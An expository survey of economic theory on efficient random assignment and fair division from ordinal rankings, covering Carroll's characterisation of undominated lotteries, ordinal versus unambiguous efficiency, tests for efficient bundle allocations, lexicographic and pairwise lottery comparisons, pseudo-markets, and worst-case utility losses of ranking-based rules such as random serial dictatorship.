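A planner doesn't always have complete rankings, since some school districts ask only for each student's top few choices. In other cases she knows more than a ranking, perhaps because people have already chosen between certain lotteries, or because she can assume that a second copy of an object is worth less to someone than the first. Carroll covers these cases by supposing that person i's utility function lies in a set $U_i$ of plausible functions. One lottery dominates another if, whatever functions people have in these sets, everyone does at least as well and someone does better.

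Carroll proved that an undominated lottery maximises a weighted total, with positive weights, for some plausible utilities. His proof requires each agent's set of plausible utility functions to be convex and *relatively open*. A set is relatively open if, from any function in it, we can move a little in any direction along which the set extends without leaving it. The functions that fit a ranking form a relatively open set, because small changes that preserve the ties also preserve the strict preferences.

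Carroll's proof compares two sets of functions. The first contains every weighted total that could be right, given what the planner knows. The second contains every function for which the undominated lottery L is best. We need a function in both sets. If there were none, a hyperplane would separate the sets, giving a direction x for shifting probability that never raises the value of any function in the first set and never lowers the value of any in the second. We then move from L in the opposite direction.

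If this leads to another lottery L′, then L′ is at least as good as L by every function in the first set. Because L′ doesn't dominate L, some function in the set rates the two equally. The set is relatively open, so we can tilt that function slightly to make L′ worse, which is a contradiction. (This fails if every function in the set is indifferent to moves along x, and Carroll deals with that case by ignoring such directions.)

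If the move leads out of the set of lotteries, it crosses one of the flat sides on which L lies. Among all lotteries, L maximizes the function that increases outward at right angles to that side, so this function belongs to the second set. The function rises along the move, so it falls in direction x, which is again a contradiction.

Each requirement is necessary, and Carroll shows this with examples that involve just one person.

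An undominated lottery may not be optimal for any plausible utility if the set of plausible utilities isn't convex. Suppose someone is choosing between a and b, and the planner knows only that she isn't indifferent. A fair coin toss is undominated, because any other lottery favours one of the two and she may prefer the other. But she would rather have the one she prefers for certain, so the toss isn't optimal for any plausible utility. It would be optimal if she were indifferent, which is halfway between preferring a and preferring b, but the planner has ruled that out.

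**Relative openness.** Suppose there are three outcomes, a, b and c, and the planner knows only that a person either prefers b to a, or likes a and b equally and prefers c to both. Getting a for certain is undominated. A lottery that gives c any chance can be worse for her, because she may prefer b to a and hate c. A lottery over only a and b may be no better, because she may be indifferent between them. But a is never her best choice, since she prefers b in the first case and c in the second.

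The planner does not need relative openness if, for every other lottery, some person has a plausible utility that ranks L strictly above it. In the second example, getting a for certain fails this stricter check for domination, because nobody could strictly prefer a to b.

The result can fail when there are infinitely many outcomes. Let the outcomes be the numbers from 0 to 1, and suppose that a person's utility for x is $ax-bx^2$ for some positive a and b. The outcome 0 is undominated, because any other lottery has a positive average of $x^2$ and is worse than 0 if b is large enough. But 0 is not optimal for any fixed a and b, because the person prefers every positive x below a/b to 0. The last step of the proof relies on the set of lotteries having flat sides, and with infinitely many outcomes the set can have curved edges.

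*Efficiency under a Combination of Ordinal and Cardinal Information on Preferences* (Athanassoglou, 2011) covers problems where some people give rankings and the planner has a set of benchmark utility functions for the others. Athanassoglou uses duality to construct a finite list of utility profiles such that every undominated lottery maximises total utility at one or more of them. Geometrically, a finite list is enough because the set of lotteries has only finitely many faces, and one profile works for all the lotteries on a face.

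### Beyond expected utility

Carroll ended his paper by asking whether similar results hold when people don't maximise expected utility. In experiments, many people don't. In the Allais paradox, for example, they choose a sure gain over a gamble with a bigger prize, but switch to the gamble when both options become less likely in a way that wouldn't affect their choice if they maximised expected utility.

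Aziz, Brandl and Brandt answered this for *skew-symmetric bilinear* utility, which Fishburn proposed in 1982. A function φ(p, q) measures how strongly a person prefers lottery p to lottery q, so she need not have a single utility number for each lottery. It satisfies φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q), and its value for a mixture of lotteries is the weighted average of its values for the lotteries mixed. Expected utility is the special case in which φ(p, q) is the difference between the expected utilities of p and q. In general, she may prefer p to q, q to r, and r to p.

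They proved that, under Carroll's conditions on the plausible sets, a lottery p is undominated if and only if there are plausible functions $\varphi_i$ and positive weights with

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,\varphi_i(p,q)\ge 0\quad\text{for every lottery } q.$$

The proof is short because it reuses Carroll's geometric argument. If we fix p as the second lottery in each comparison, the function is linear in the first lottery, so it behaves like an ordinary utility function.

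Some of the consequences don't carry over. Suppose people prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give them the better result. Someone who ranks three objects a, b, c would then take a 2/3 chance of a and a 1/3 chance of c over b for certain. Now suppose that four people rank four outcomes as follows:

| Person | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d |
| 2 | d, b, c, a |
| 3 | a, b, d, c |
| 4 | c, then a and d equally, then b |

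A fair toss between b and c is inefficient, because replacing it with a fair toss between a and d leaves persons 1, 2 and 4 indifferent and benefits person 3, who does better with probability 3/4. But a lottery with a 1/4 chance of b and a 3/4 chance of c is efficient, so with these preferences efficiency depends on the probabilities as well as the possible outcomes.

Under expected utility, the ordinally efficient lotteries form a union of faces, which includes its own edges, so a sequence of them can't converge to an inefficient lottery. This can fail for more general preferences. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) gives a sequence of efficient random assignments, each maximising a weighted total in Fishburn's sense, that converges to a dominated one. However, if at every point in the sequence no alternative makes everybody strictly better off, the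 same is true at the limit.

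## When only rankings are known, is an allocation efficient for some utilities or for all?

An ordinally efficient lottery maximizes total expected utility for some utilities consistent with the rankings, but those may not be people's actual utilities. Under their actual utilities, another lottery may make several people better off and nobody worse off.

### Equal chances for three people

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo all rank three objects in the order a, b, c, and the planner gives each person a one-third chance of each object. This lottery is ordinally efficient, as every lottery is when people have the same ranking. Suppose also that Ada values the objects at 1, 0.9 and 0, and Ben values them at 1, 0.1 and 0.

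| | Chances of a, b, c | Expected utility | New chances | New expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | (1 + 0.9)/3 ≈ 0.63 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | 1/6 + 2/3 × 0.9 ≈ 0.77 |
| Ben | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | (1 + 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.37 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 0.5 |

Under the new lottery, Ada's and Ben's chances of each object still add up to 2/3, so Cleo can keep her equal chances. Ada and Ben each gain 2/15, about 0.13, in expected utility. In effect, Ben has traded Ada his 1/3 chance of b for a 1/6 chance of a and a 1/6 chance of c.

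A planner who knows only the rankings can't tell that this is an improvement. Ada's chance of getting her favourite object falls from 1/3 to 1/6, but her chance of avoiding c rises from 2/3 to 5/6. Ben's chance of getting his favourite rises, but his chance of avoiding c falls. So for each of them, neither the old lottery nor the new one stochastically dominates the other.

Ada and Ben could gain from trading even if their tastes differed less. Scale each person's values so that a is worth 1 and c is worth 0, and let v be the value of b. Suppose one person gives another a small chance of b in return for an equal chance, a fraction t of it for a and the rest for c. The first person gains if t is above her v, and the second gains if t is below hers. Any two people with different values of v can therefore both gain by choosing a t in between. Equal chances are efficient only if all three people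 have the same v, and then every lottery gives the same total of these scaled values.

Heo and colleagues give an example in which replacing an ordinally efficient lottery nearly doubles everyone's expected utility. Three people again rank a first, b second and c third. Person 1 has an even chance of a and c, and the other two each have chances of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 of getting a, b and c. Suppose everyone values a at 1 and c at 0, but person 1 values b at nearly 1 and the others value it at just over 0. If person 1 instead gets b for certain and the others each get an even chance of a and c, person 1's expected utility rises from 0.5 to nearly 1, and the others' rises from just over 0.25 to 0.5.

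### Efficient at every fitting utility

To be sure that no such improvement exists, the planner needs a lottery that is ex ante efficient at every set of utilities that fits the rankings. Allan Gibbard used this standard in 1977 for voting schemes involving chance. Heo and colleagues apply it to the assignment of objects and call it *unambiguous efficiency*. They call ordinal efficiency "ambiguous efficiency" because it guarantees efficiency only at some of the utilities that fit the rankings.

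Unambiguous efficiency can also be defined without utilities. A lottery is unambiguously efficient if every other lottery is worse for somebody by stochastic dominance. Any change then lowers someone's expected utility, whatever utilities fit her ranking. If the condition fails, some other lottery is not worse for anybody by stochastic dominance. Everyone whose chances change then prefers that lottery at some utilities that fit their ranking, so the original lottery is inefficient at those utilities.

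Heo and colleagues trace ordinal efficiency to Pareto's description of efficiency, which rules out trades that help both parties. They trace unambiguous efficiency to Edgeworth's description, under which nobody can gain unless someone else loses. The two descriptions are equivalent if we can say which of any two lotteries a person prefers, but for many pairs of lotteries we can't determine this from rankings alone.

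Some familiar lotteries meet the stronger standard. In the four-person example, persons 1 and 2 rank the objects a, b, c, d, persons 3 and 4 rank them b, a, d, c, and the probabilistic serial rule gives everyone an even chance of her first and third choices. Since each person is already sure of a top-three object, any change to her lottery hurts her, whatever utilities fit her ranking, unless it raises her chance of getting her favourite or her chance of getting one of her top two. She has no chance of her second choice, so raising the first chance also raises the second. Everyone's top two are a and b, and the four people's chances of getting one of these always add up to 2. These chances can't rise for everyone whose lottery changes, so any change hurts somebody, whatever utilities fit her ranking.

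### How much chance the stronger standard allows

If a lottery is unambiguously efficient, no two people can both have a chance of the same three objects. Suppose two people both have a chance of a, b and c. If they rank two of these objects differently, they can swap chances and both gain. If they both rank them a, b, c, one can give the other some of her chance of a and c for an equal total chance of b, as Ada did with Ben, and both would gain for some utilities that fit their rankings.

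A person can still have a chance of many objects. Heo and colleagues construct an eight-person example in which one person has a chance of all eight, but nobody else shares more than two of them with her. They also show that, as with ordinal efficiency, the planner can change the chances, even reducing some to zero, without losing unambiguous efficiency, as long as no zero chance becomes positive.

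The limits are much tighter when everybody has the same ranking. Someone who has a chance of a and c can trade with anyone who has a chance of b, even if they share no objects. So nobody can have a chance of objects both above and below one that somebody else might get, and each person must get either one object for certain or a gamble between two neighbouring objects in the ranking. If six people rank six rooms alike, the most the planner can randomise is to form three pairs and have one toss a coin for the best two rooms, another for the next two, and the last for the worst two.

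The same limits apply when people choose in a random order. We know that drawing from all possible orders can be ordinally inefficient with four or more people. Harless and Phan (2022), whose result Heo and colleagues restate, showed that a planner can randomise freely among three people with neighbouring places in the order, if everyone else's place is fixed. The lottery is then ordinally efficient for any rankings, but adding any further order would make it inefficient for some rankings. (Some other sets of orders also have this property.)

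Heo and colleagues prove that, for unambiguous efficiency, the planner can randomise only between two orders that differ by a swap of two neighbours. The proof supposes that everyone ranks the objects the same way. If person i chooses third in one order and fifth in another, she may get either the third-best object or the fifth-best. Someone else has a chance of the fourth-best, and the two could trade.

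### Rules that always meet the standard

Heo and colleagues also describe the rules that are unambiguously efficient for every set of rankings, under four further conditions:

- Truth-telling always gives a person a lottery at least as good by stochastic dominance as any lie would.
- Nobody can change other people's lotteries by changing her report unless her own lottery changes too.
- Renaming the objects makes no difference to who gets what.
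- If someone reorders only the objects she ranks below a, nobody's chance of a changes.

The rules that meet all these conditions are called *hierarchies of monarchies and diarchies*. At each step, either one person takes the best lottery she can from what is left, or two people toss a possibly weighted coin to decide which of them chooses first. Two people can toss only when no object is partly taken. Who goes next can depend on who has already chosen and on how many objects any two of those people both have a chance of getting, but not on which objects these are.

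In one of their examples, persons 1 and 2 toss a coin that lets person 1 choose first with probability 1/3. If exactly one object could go to either of them, persons 5, 4 and 3 then choose in that order.

| Person, in order of choice | Ranking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, e, d, c, b | 1/3 a, 2/3 e |
| 2 | a, b, d, e, c | 2/3 a, 1/3 b |
| 5 | b, a, c, e, d | 2/3 b, 1/3 c |
| 4 | a, e, b, c, d | 1/3 e, 2/3 c |
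| 3 | b, e, c, a, d | d |

Person 5 takes the remaining 2/3 of b and, since a is gone, completes her lottery with c. Person 4 takes the last third of e and the rest of c. Person 3 gets her last choice for certain.

With three people, either one always chooses first and the other two toss a coin for second place, or two toss a coin for first place and the third always chooses last. Extending the coin toss to all three would keep the four further conditions and ordinal efficiency, but the lottery might no longer be efficient for all utilities that fit the rankings. In voting, where everyone shares one outcome, Gibbard proved that a scheme that uses only rankings, gives nobody a reason to lie and is unambiguously efficient must follow one person's wishes and cannot use chance.

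### Which standard should a planner use?

Heo and colleagues argue for the stronger standard because people do have preferences over lotteries, even if the planner can't observe them. If the planner calls a lottery efficient, she should be able to say that no gains are left at those preferences. The guarantee also covers people who don't maximise expected utility, as long as they always prefer a lottery to any other that it stochastically dominates.

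But the stronger standard conflicts with *equal treatment of equals*, the requirement that people with the same ranking get the same lottery. If three people rank the objects alike, equal treatment gives each of them an equal chance of each object, which fails the stronger standard. The planner could instead let Ada and Ben toss a coin for a and b and give Cleo c for certain. This is efficient for all utilities that fit the rankings, but Cleo's expected utility falls to 0, and the rankings give no reason to choose her rather than Ada or Ben. Drawing lots to decide who gets c doesn't solve the problem, because everyone would then have equal chances again.

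Equal treatment can forgo large gains in utility, though. Suppose n people rank n objects alike. Person 1 values her favourite at 1, her second choice at almost 1 and the rest at almost 0, while the others value their favourite at 1 and everything else at almost 0. With equal chances, her expected utility is about 2/n. The others would give her their chances of the second object in exchange for her chances of the worse objects and a very small extra chance of the first. Heo and colleagues show that she can end up almost certain to get one of the top two, without anyone else losing. With 100 people, her expected utility rises from about 0.02 to nearly 1.

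To make this improvement, the planner would need to know which person values b at 0.9 and which at 0.1. If she gave Ada and Ben their new lotteries but Ben was the one who valued b at 0.9, Ada's expected utility would fall from 0.37 to 0.23 and Ben's from 0.63 to 0.5. When a lottery fails ordinal efficiency, the planner can use the cycle of arrows to find an improvement and carry it out. When it fails only the stronger standard, she learns that some improvement might exist, but not which one.

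Ordinal efficiency is therefore the better minimum requirement for a planner who has only rankings and wants to treat people equally. The stronger standard is more useful when an order of precedence, such as seniority, is already accepted, or when she wants to check a claim that a lottery leaves no gains from trade. If the gains are likely to be large, she can let people trade their chances or ask how strong their preferences are. Heo and colleagues leave open how much fairness is compatible with unambiguous efficiency.

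### Rankings of items and choices between bundles

The same two standards exist for people who receive several whole items, because a person's ranking of items doesn't fully determine their ranking of bundles. Assume that a bundle always gets better when an item is added or replaced with one the person ranks higher. Brams and colleagues call an allocation *Pareto-ensuring* if it is efficient for all rankings of bundles that fit people's rankings of items, and *Pareto-possible* if it is efficient for some.

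Bouveret, Endriss and Lang, in *Fair Division under Ordinal Preferences*, use the terms *necessarily* and *possibly* Pareto efficient. A person prefers bundle A to a different bundle B under all positive additive values that fit her ranking exactly when A has at least as many items as B and she ranks her favourite item in A at least as high as her favourite in B, her second favourite in A at least as high as her second favourite in B, and so on for every item in B. This condition is the counterpart of stochastic dominance.

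Alice ranks the items x, y, z, and George ranks them x, z, y. Suppose Alice gets x and George gets y and z. This allocation is efficient if Alice values x, y and z at 12, 4 and 2 and George values them at 6, 3 and 4. Alice would then lose by giving up x, even for both y and z, and George would lose by giving her an item without getting x in return. The allocation is also fractionally efficient, because it maximises the weighted total if Alice's weight is between 1/2 and 3/4 of George's.

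But if Alice's values are 8, 7 and 6 and George's are 7, 1 and 2, giving Alice y and z and George x raises her utility from 8 to 13 and his from 3 to 7. The rankings are the same in both cases.

If Alice gets x and y and George gets z, the allocation is efficient for all positive values. George can gain only by keeping z and getting more, or by getting x in place of z. In the first case, Alice loses at least one item and gets nothing back. In the second, she gets at most z in exchange for x, and she likes z less than x.

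| Alice gets | George gets | Efficient at |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | nothing | all positive values |
| x, y | z | all positive values |
| y | x, z | all positive values |
| nothing | x, y, z | all positive values |
| x | y, z | some values |
| y, z | x | some values |
| x, z | y | no values |
| z | x, y | no values |

The guarantee covers only divisions of whole items. For example, Alice might value x, y and z at 10, 9 and 8, and George might value them at 100, 1 and 2. If she has x and y and he has z, both would benefit if he gave her z for half of x. She would lose 5 and gain 8, and he would lose 2 and gain 50. The guarantee also requires positive values. If z might be worthless to Alice, even giving her everything might be inefficient.

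### Testing bundles by looking for trades

*Efficient Reallocation under Additive and Responsive Preferences* (Aziz, Biró and colleagues, 2016) shows that a planner can look for two types of trade to determine whether an allocation is efficient for some additive utilities that fit the rankings, and whether it is efficient for all of them.

An allocation is efficient at some values that fit the rankings exactly when people can't gain by trading single items around a cycle. If nobody is indifferent between items, a gain means that everyone gets an item she prefers to the one she gives up. Such a trade is an improvement at all values that fit the rankings, so an allocation that allows one is efficient at none of them.

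If there is no such cycle, the allocation is efficient when people have *lexicographic* utilities, under which each item is worth more than all lower-ranked items combined, as with values of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Suppose another allocation were better at these utilities. Then somebody must have lost an item to someone else. Items she ranks lower can't make up for the loss, so she must have received an item she ranks higher. The previous owner of that item must have received something she prefers to it, and so on. There are finitely many items, so this chain eventually forms a cycle, which contradicts the assumption.

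Bouveret and colleagues call an allocation possibly efficient if no other allocation is better under every ranking of bundles that fits the known rankings. In principle, ruling out different alternatives might take different rankings of bundles, as it might with lotteries. The result above shows that for additive utilities, the lexicographic values rule out all alternatives at once.

An allocation is efficient for all utilities that fit the rankings if and only if it allows no profitable cycle of single-item trades and no *one-for-two swap*. Such a swap is possible if someone has two items and ranks another person's item above each of them. She may value that item more than her two together, while its owner may prefer the two. For example, George could trade y and z for Alice's x.

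To see why such swaps are the only obstacle to efficiency, suppose there are none and nobody is indifferent between items. Then each person has her top few items, possibly none, and at most one other item, which we call her spare. Suppose another allocation is at least as good for everyone, for some values that fit the rankings.

1. Nobody can have fewer items than before, because even her favourite items in that smaller number are worth less than what she had. The total number of items is fixed, so everyone has exactly as many as before.
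2. Nobody can receive an item she ranks below her spare, because the rest of her bundle could not make up the difference. So if her bundle changes, she must give up her spare and receive only items she prefers to it.
3. Whoever receives her spare has also changed bundles, so she prefers it to her own spare, which she gives to someone else. Following the spares from person to person leads to a profitable cycle of single items, which we assumed did not exist.

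This test shows how unequal an allocation must sometimes be to guarantee efficiency. Suppose three people rank ten items alike. The two who don't get the top item prefer it to everything they have, so each can have at most one item. The person with the top item must have at least eight. An allocation that is only possibly efficient can be much more equal. If everyone has the same ranking, no cycle of single-item trades can benefit everyone in it, so every allocation is possibly efficient.

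Planners who accept the weaker standard can also avoid obvious envy if there are enough items. An allocation is *possibly envy-free* if, for each person, some ranking of bundles consistent with her ranking of items puts her own bundle above everyone else's. Bouveret and colleagues show that when n people have k different favourite items between them, an allocation that is both possibly envy-free and possibly efficient exists exactly when there are at least 2n − k items. Anyone who gets a single item that isn't her favourite is sure to envy the person who has her favourite. So at most k people can have one item and the rest need at least two, which requires at least 2n − k items in total. With four people and two different favourites, six items are enough but five are not.

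To find such an allocation, the planner calls people in turn, and anyone whose favourite item is still there takes it and leaves. The others choose one item each, then a second in reverse order, and the last to choose takes anything left over. Finding an allocation that is free of envy and efficient under every ranking consistent with what is known is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case. Often no such allocation exists, since one is possible only if everyone has a different favourite and the number of items is a multiple of the number of people.

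Knowing exact values can make it harder to test whether an allocation is efficient. Suppose Ada owns an heirloom worth 50 to her and 50.5 to Ben, and Ben owns coins worth 100 in total. Ada and Ben value each coin equally, at a whole number below 50. The allocation is inefficient exactly when some of the coins add up to 50, because Ben could then swap those coins for the heirloom and gain 0.5 while Ada loses nothing. Aziz and colleagues use this kind of example to show that testing efficiency is hard even for two people with the same ranking. A planner who knows only the ranking can tell at once that the allocation is efficient for some values that fit the ranking, because Ada has the item both like best. It is not efficient for all such values, because for some of them Ben would give up two coins for the heirloom and Ada would accept.

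### Comparing lotteries from the top or from the bottom

Stochastic dominance cannot rank every pair of lotteries, but a planner can rank more of them by assuming more about how people choose. Under *downward lexicographic* comparison, a person prefers the lottery that gives her a higher chance of her favourite object. If those chances are equal, she compares her chances of her second choice, and so on. Under *upward lexicographic* comparison, she prefers the lottery that gives her a lower chance of her last choice, then of her second-to-last if those are equal, and so on.

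Cho and Dogan (2016) show in *Equivalence of efficiency notions for ordinal assignment problems* that, under both kinds of comparison, the efficient lotteries are exactly the ordinally efficient ones. The set of efficient lotteries therefore does not shrink, even though everyone can now compare any two lotteries.

The cycle test explains why. Suppose that, by downward comparison, lottery Q is better than P for someone and worse for nobody. Then for each person whose chances change, the best object whose chance changes must become more likely. Somebody else must lose some chance of that object. Since the best object whose chance changes for this second person becomes more likely, it must be one she ranks higher, so there is an arrow from it to the object she is now less likely to get. Somebody must in turn lose some chance of that better object, and the arrows eventually form a cycle. P is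 therefore ordinally inefficient. For upward comparison, the same argument works with the worst object whose chance changes.

This works only if everyone compares lotteries in the same direction. In the three-person example, suppose Ada cares most about avoiding c, and Ben cares most about getting a. Both gain if Ben gives Ada some of his chance of b in return for equal amounts of her chances of a and c, so giving everyone an equal chance of each good is no longer efficient.

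The result doesn't extend to expected utilities that merely fall steeply. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* infers from it that the probabilistic serial rule is efficient when utilities fall rapidly at the top or at the bottom of the ranking, but this is not true in general. Suppose three people all rank a above b above c, so the rule gives each of them an equal chance of each good. If two of them value a at 1 and c at 0, but one values b at 0.1 and the other at 0.01, both can gain if the second gives the first some chance of b in exchange for a small chance of a and a larger chance of c.

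### Comparing lotteries by which is more likely to win

Under *pairwise comparison*, a person prefers whichever of two lotteries is more likely to give her the better object. If one lottery stochastically dominates another, she also prefers it by pairwise comparison. Efficiency by pairwise comparison is therefore more demanding than ordinal efficiency, but every unambiguously efficient lottery is also efficient in this sense.

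The probabilistic serial rule often produces an allocation that is not efficient for all utilities consistent with the rankings. Suppose persons 1, 2 and 3 rank four objects in the order a, b, c, d, and person 4 ranks them b, a, c, d.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persons 1, 2 and 3, probabilistic serial | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Person 4, probabilistic serial | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
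| Persons 1, 2 and 3, alternative | 1/3 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 5/24 |
| Person 4, alternative | 0 | 5/8 | 0 | 3/8 |

Person 4 gives up her chance of c for more chance of b and d. The alternative gives her a better object than the original with probability 180/576 and a worse one with probability 162/576. For each of the others, the probabilities are 212/576 and 210/576. All four people therefore prefer the alternative, though three of them only barely. If everyone values her choices at 3, 2, 1 and 0, person 4's expected utility also rises, from 1.75 to 1.875, and the others' stays the same.

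Such cases are common. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* reports simulations by Morawski (2022), who sampled thousands of sets of rankings. With four people, more than a quarter of the sampled sets allowed another lottery that everyone preferred to the probabilistic serial one, and with seven people more than 90% did. Random serial dictatorship could be improved on in this way even more often. These figures count improvements as slight as 212 to 210, and real people's rankings may be more alike than random ones. But the gains can be large. With five people, the probability of doing better under the alternative can exceed the probability of doing worse by more than 1/3.

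A planner can avoid this waste by using a *pseudo-market*, which Hylland and Zeckhauser proposed in 1979 for people who maximise expected utility. Everyone gets the same amount of pretend money to spend on chances of objects. Each person buys the lottery she likes best among those she can afford, choosing the cheapest if several tie. The planner sets prices at which people together demand exactly one of each object. Nobody envies anyone else's lottery, because everyone has the same budget and could have bought it. The result is also efficient. Any lottery a person prefers to her own costs more than her own, and any lottery she likes equally costs at least as much. A reallocation that made someone better off and nobody worse off would therefore raise the total cost of the lotteries, which is impossible because that total always equals the sum of the objects' prices.

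The paper extends this argument to pairwise comparison. For example, suppose three people rank three objects in the orders abc, acb and bac. Each has 1/3 to spend, and the prices of a, b and c are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The first two people each buy half a chance of a and half a chance of c, and the third buys b for certain.

| Rule | Always efficient by pairwise comparison? | Always free of envy by pairwise comparison? |
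|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | no | no |
| Probabilistic serial rule | no | yes |
| Popular assignment | yes | no |
| Pseudo-market | yes | yes |

A lottery is *popular* if no other lottery would win an expected majority against it. In the pseudo-market, people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. With expected utilities, even approximating the right prices is computationally hard, and nobody knows whether that is also true for pairwise comparison. A person's pairwise preferences between lotteries can also form a cycle when there are four or more objects.

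## How much total utility can be lost by relying on rankings?

Suppose Ada and Ben both prefer room a to room b. Ada values the rooms at 10 and 0, and Ben values them at 1 and 0. If Ada gets a, the total is 10, and if Ben gets it, the total is 1. Both assignments are Pareto efficient, and a planner who has only the rankings can't tell which has the higher total. Tossing a coin for room a gives an expected total of 5.5, which limits the expected loss to 4.5.

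With n people and no negative utilities, giving everyone an equal chance of each object always yields an expected total utility of at least 1/n of the maximum, because each object has a 1/n chance of going to the person who gets it in the utility-maximizing assignment. No rule that uses only rankings can guarantee a larger fraction. If everyone ranks the objects alike, someone has at most a 1/n chance of getting the top one, and that person may value it a million times as much as anyone values anything else.

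### Putting utilities on one scale

To say more about losses, economists first put everyone's utilities on a common scale. *On the fair division of a random object* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Sandomirskiy, 2019) describes a manager who learns that a job would cost one repairman 5 units of effort and another 3. She can't tell who should do it, because 5 may be low for the first man and 3 high for the second. The paper divides each person's numbers by his average. The other common method sets a person's worst outcome at 0 and his best at 1.

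Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang (2014), in *Social welfare in one-sided matchings*, study the 0-to-1 scale and a scale on which each person's values sum to 1. On both scales, Ada and Ben value the rooms at 1 and 0, so the two assignments have the same total utility and the loss disappears.

But the choice of scale affects what counts as a loss. Suppose Ada hardly cares whether she gets room a or room b, while Ben badly wants a. If each person's values sum to 1, Ada's might be 0.51 for a and 0.49 for b, and Ben's 1 and 0. The total is then 1.49 if Ben gets a and 0.51 if Ada does. On the 0-to-1 scale, both people's values become 1 and 0, so the total is 1 whoever gets a.

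### The worst case

On the 0-to-1 scale, relying on rankings can reduce total utility once there are three people. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo all rank object a first, b second and c third. Ada values b at almost 1, and the other two value it at almost 0. The greatest total is about 2, with b going to Ada and a to Ben or Cleo. Giving everyone an equal chance of each object yields an expected total of about 4/3, or two thirds of the greatest total. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues found that two thirds is the worst case for random serial dictatorship with three people, and that no other rule based on rankings can guarantee a larger share.

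The share shrinks as the group grows. In their construction for a hundred people, everyone again ranks the objects alike. One person values only the top object at close to 1, another the top two, another the top three, and so on up to a tenth person, who values the top ten. The other ninety people value only the top object. All remaining values are close to 0. The planner could give each of the ten people the lowest-ranked object that she values, for a total of about 10. With equal chances, the expected total is the sum of all the values divided by 100:

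$$\frac{(1+2+\dots+10)+90}{100}=1.45.$$

With ten thousand people, equal chances in the same construction yield a total utility of about 1.5 out of a possible 100. The greatest total grows with the square root of the number of people, while equal chances never yield much more than 1.5.

A rule that favours some people over others has the same problem. We can't tell from the rankings who the ten people are, so the rule's average total over all the ways of dealing out these hundred sets of values is again 1.45. In at least one of those cases, its total must be 1.45 or less. Requiring ordinal efficiency doesn't help, because every lottery is ordinally efficient when people have the same ranking.

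In the example from Heo and colleagues where one person loses almost everything under equal treatment, the loss in total utility is more modest, since the total is about 1 when it could be about 2. They cite a stronger result by Pycia (2014), who showed that the share of total utility lost can be arbitrarily large. This holds for rules that use only rankings, treat equals equally, satisfy a technical regularity condition and, at least in large groups, are ordinally efficient and give no one a reason to lie.

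Random serial dictatorship can't do much worse than the hundred-person example suggests. To prove this, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues first show that they need to consider only values close to 0 or 1. If we shift someone's middle values up or down together without changing their order, the rule still gives everyone the same chance of each good. Its total utility and the greatest possible total then each change at a constant rate, so their ratio moves in one direction and is lowest at one end of the range.

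Suppose the best assignment gives k people an object worth about 1 to them. The first person to choose always gets her favourite, so the rule's total is at least 1. If k is at most √n, that is at least about 1/√n of the greatest total. If k is larger, we count how many of the k people are still waiting with their object still available. Each turn removes at most two of them, the person choosing and the person whose object she takes. After l turns at least k − 2l are left, so the next person to choose is one of them, and gets at least about 1, with probability at least (k − 2l)/n. Summing these probabilities until k − 2l reaches 0 gives a total of about k²/(4n), which is k/(4n) of the greatest total and so at least 1/(4√n).

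*Efficiency of Truthful and Symmetric Mechanisms in One-sided Matching* (2014) gives a sharper guarantee that random serial dictatorship achieves at least the greatest total divided by √(en), where e is about 2.718. For a hundred people, that is at least 6% of the greatest total, and the construction shows that random serial dictatorship sometimes achieves only 14.5%.

Asking people to say in numbers how much they value each object doesn't remove the problem, because they may lie. If a rule favoured people who say they love an object, others who like it only moderately would say the same. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved that if a rule never rewards a lie, the share of the maximum total utility it can guarantee also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, even if it uses numbers.

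Numbers do help slightly with three people. The planner draws a random order and asks the first person for the value α of her second choice on the 0-to-1 scale. She gets her favourite with probability (6 − 2α³)/8, her second choice with probability (1 + 3α²)/8, and otherwise her last choice. The other two then choose in turn. If her true value is v, her expected utility is

$$\frac{6-2\alpha^3+v(1+3\alpha^2)}{8},$$

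which is greatest when α = v, so she has no reason to lie. This rule always keeps at least 69.9% of the greatest total, compared with 66.7% for random serial dictatorship.

### Without a lottery

Caragiannis, Gkatzelis and Homrighausen (2026), in *The Distortion of Prior-Independent b-Matching Mechanisms*, define a rule's *distortion* as the ratio of the greatest possible total utility to the total the rule achieves. When each person's values sum to 1, the lowest worst-case distortion that rules relying on rankings can achieve grows in proportion to √n if they use lotteries and n² if they don't.

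An example shows how a deterministic assignment can lose so much. Suppose 101 people all rank object a first. Ada gets it, but she values all the objects almost equally, at about 1/101 each. The other hundred people form fifty pairs, and each pair shares a second choice that no other pair has. The member who gets it cares only about a, while her partner values a and their second choice at about 1/2 each. Everyone but Ada therefore gets almost no utility, and the total is about 0.01. If the planner had given a to someone who cares only about a, and each pair's second choice to the partner who wanted it, the total would have been about 26.

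Random serial dictatorship guarantees an expected total utility of at least 1 on this scale. Each person has at least an l/n chance of being among the first l to choose, in which case she gets one of her top l objects. Her lottery is therefore at least as good as an equal chance of getting each object, which is worth 1/n to her.

### When tastes vary at random

These examples are extreme, and Caragiannis and colleagues argue that worst cases are too pessimistic. They instead assume that people's values are random and that each object is equally likely to be a person's favourite. The best possible distortion is then e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, for groups of any size, so a planner can always keep about 63% of the greatest expected total.

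A planner who sees only people's rankings can't guarantee more than about 63% of the maximum total utility in a large group. Suppose that each of n people values each of n objects at 1 with probability 1/n² and at 0 otherwise, and ranks equally valued objects at random. On average, there is one value of 1 in the group. Whoever has it ranks that object first, but everyone else ranks some object first too, so the planner can't tell from the rankings who has it. The chance that nobody ranks a given object first is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37% when n is large. Only about 63% of people can therefore get their favourite, so the person with the value of 1 gets that object at most about 63% of the time.

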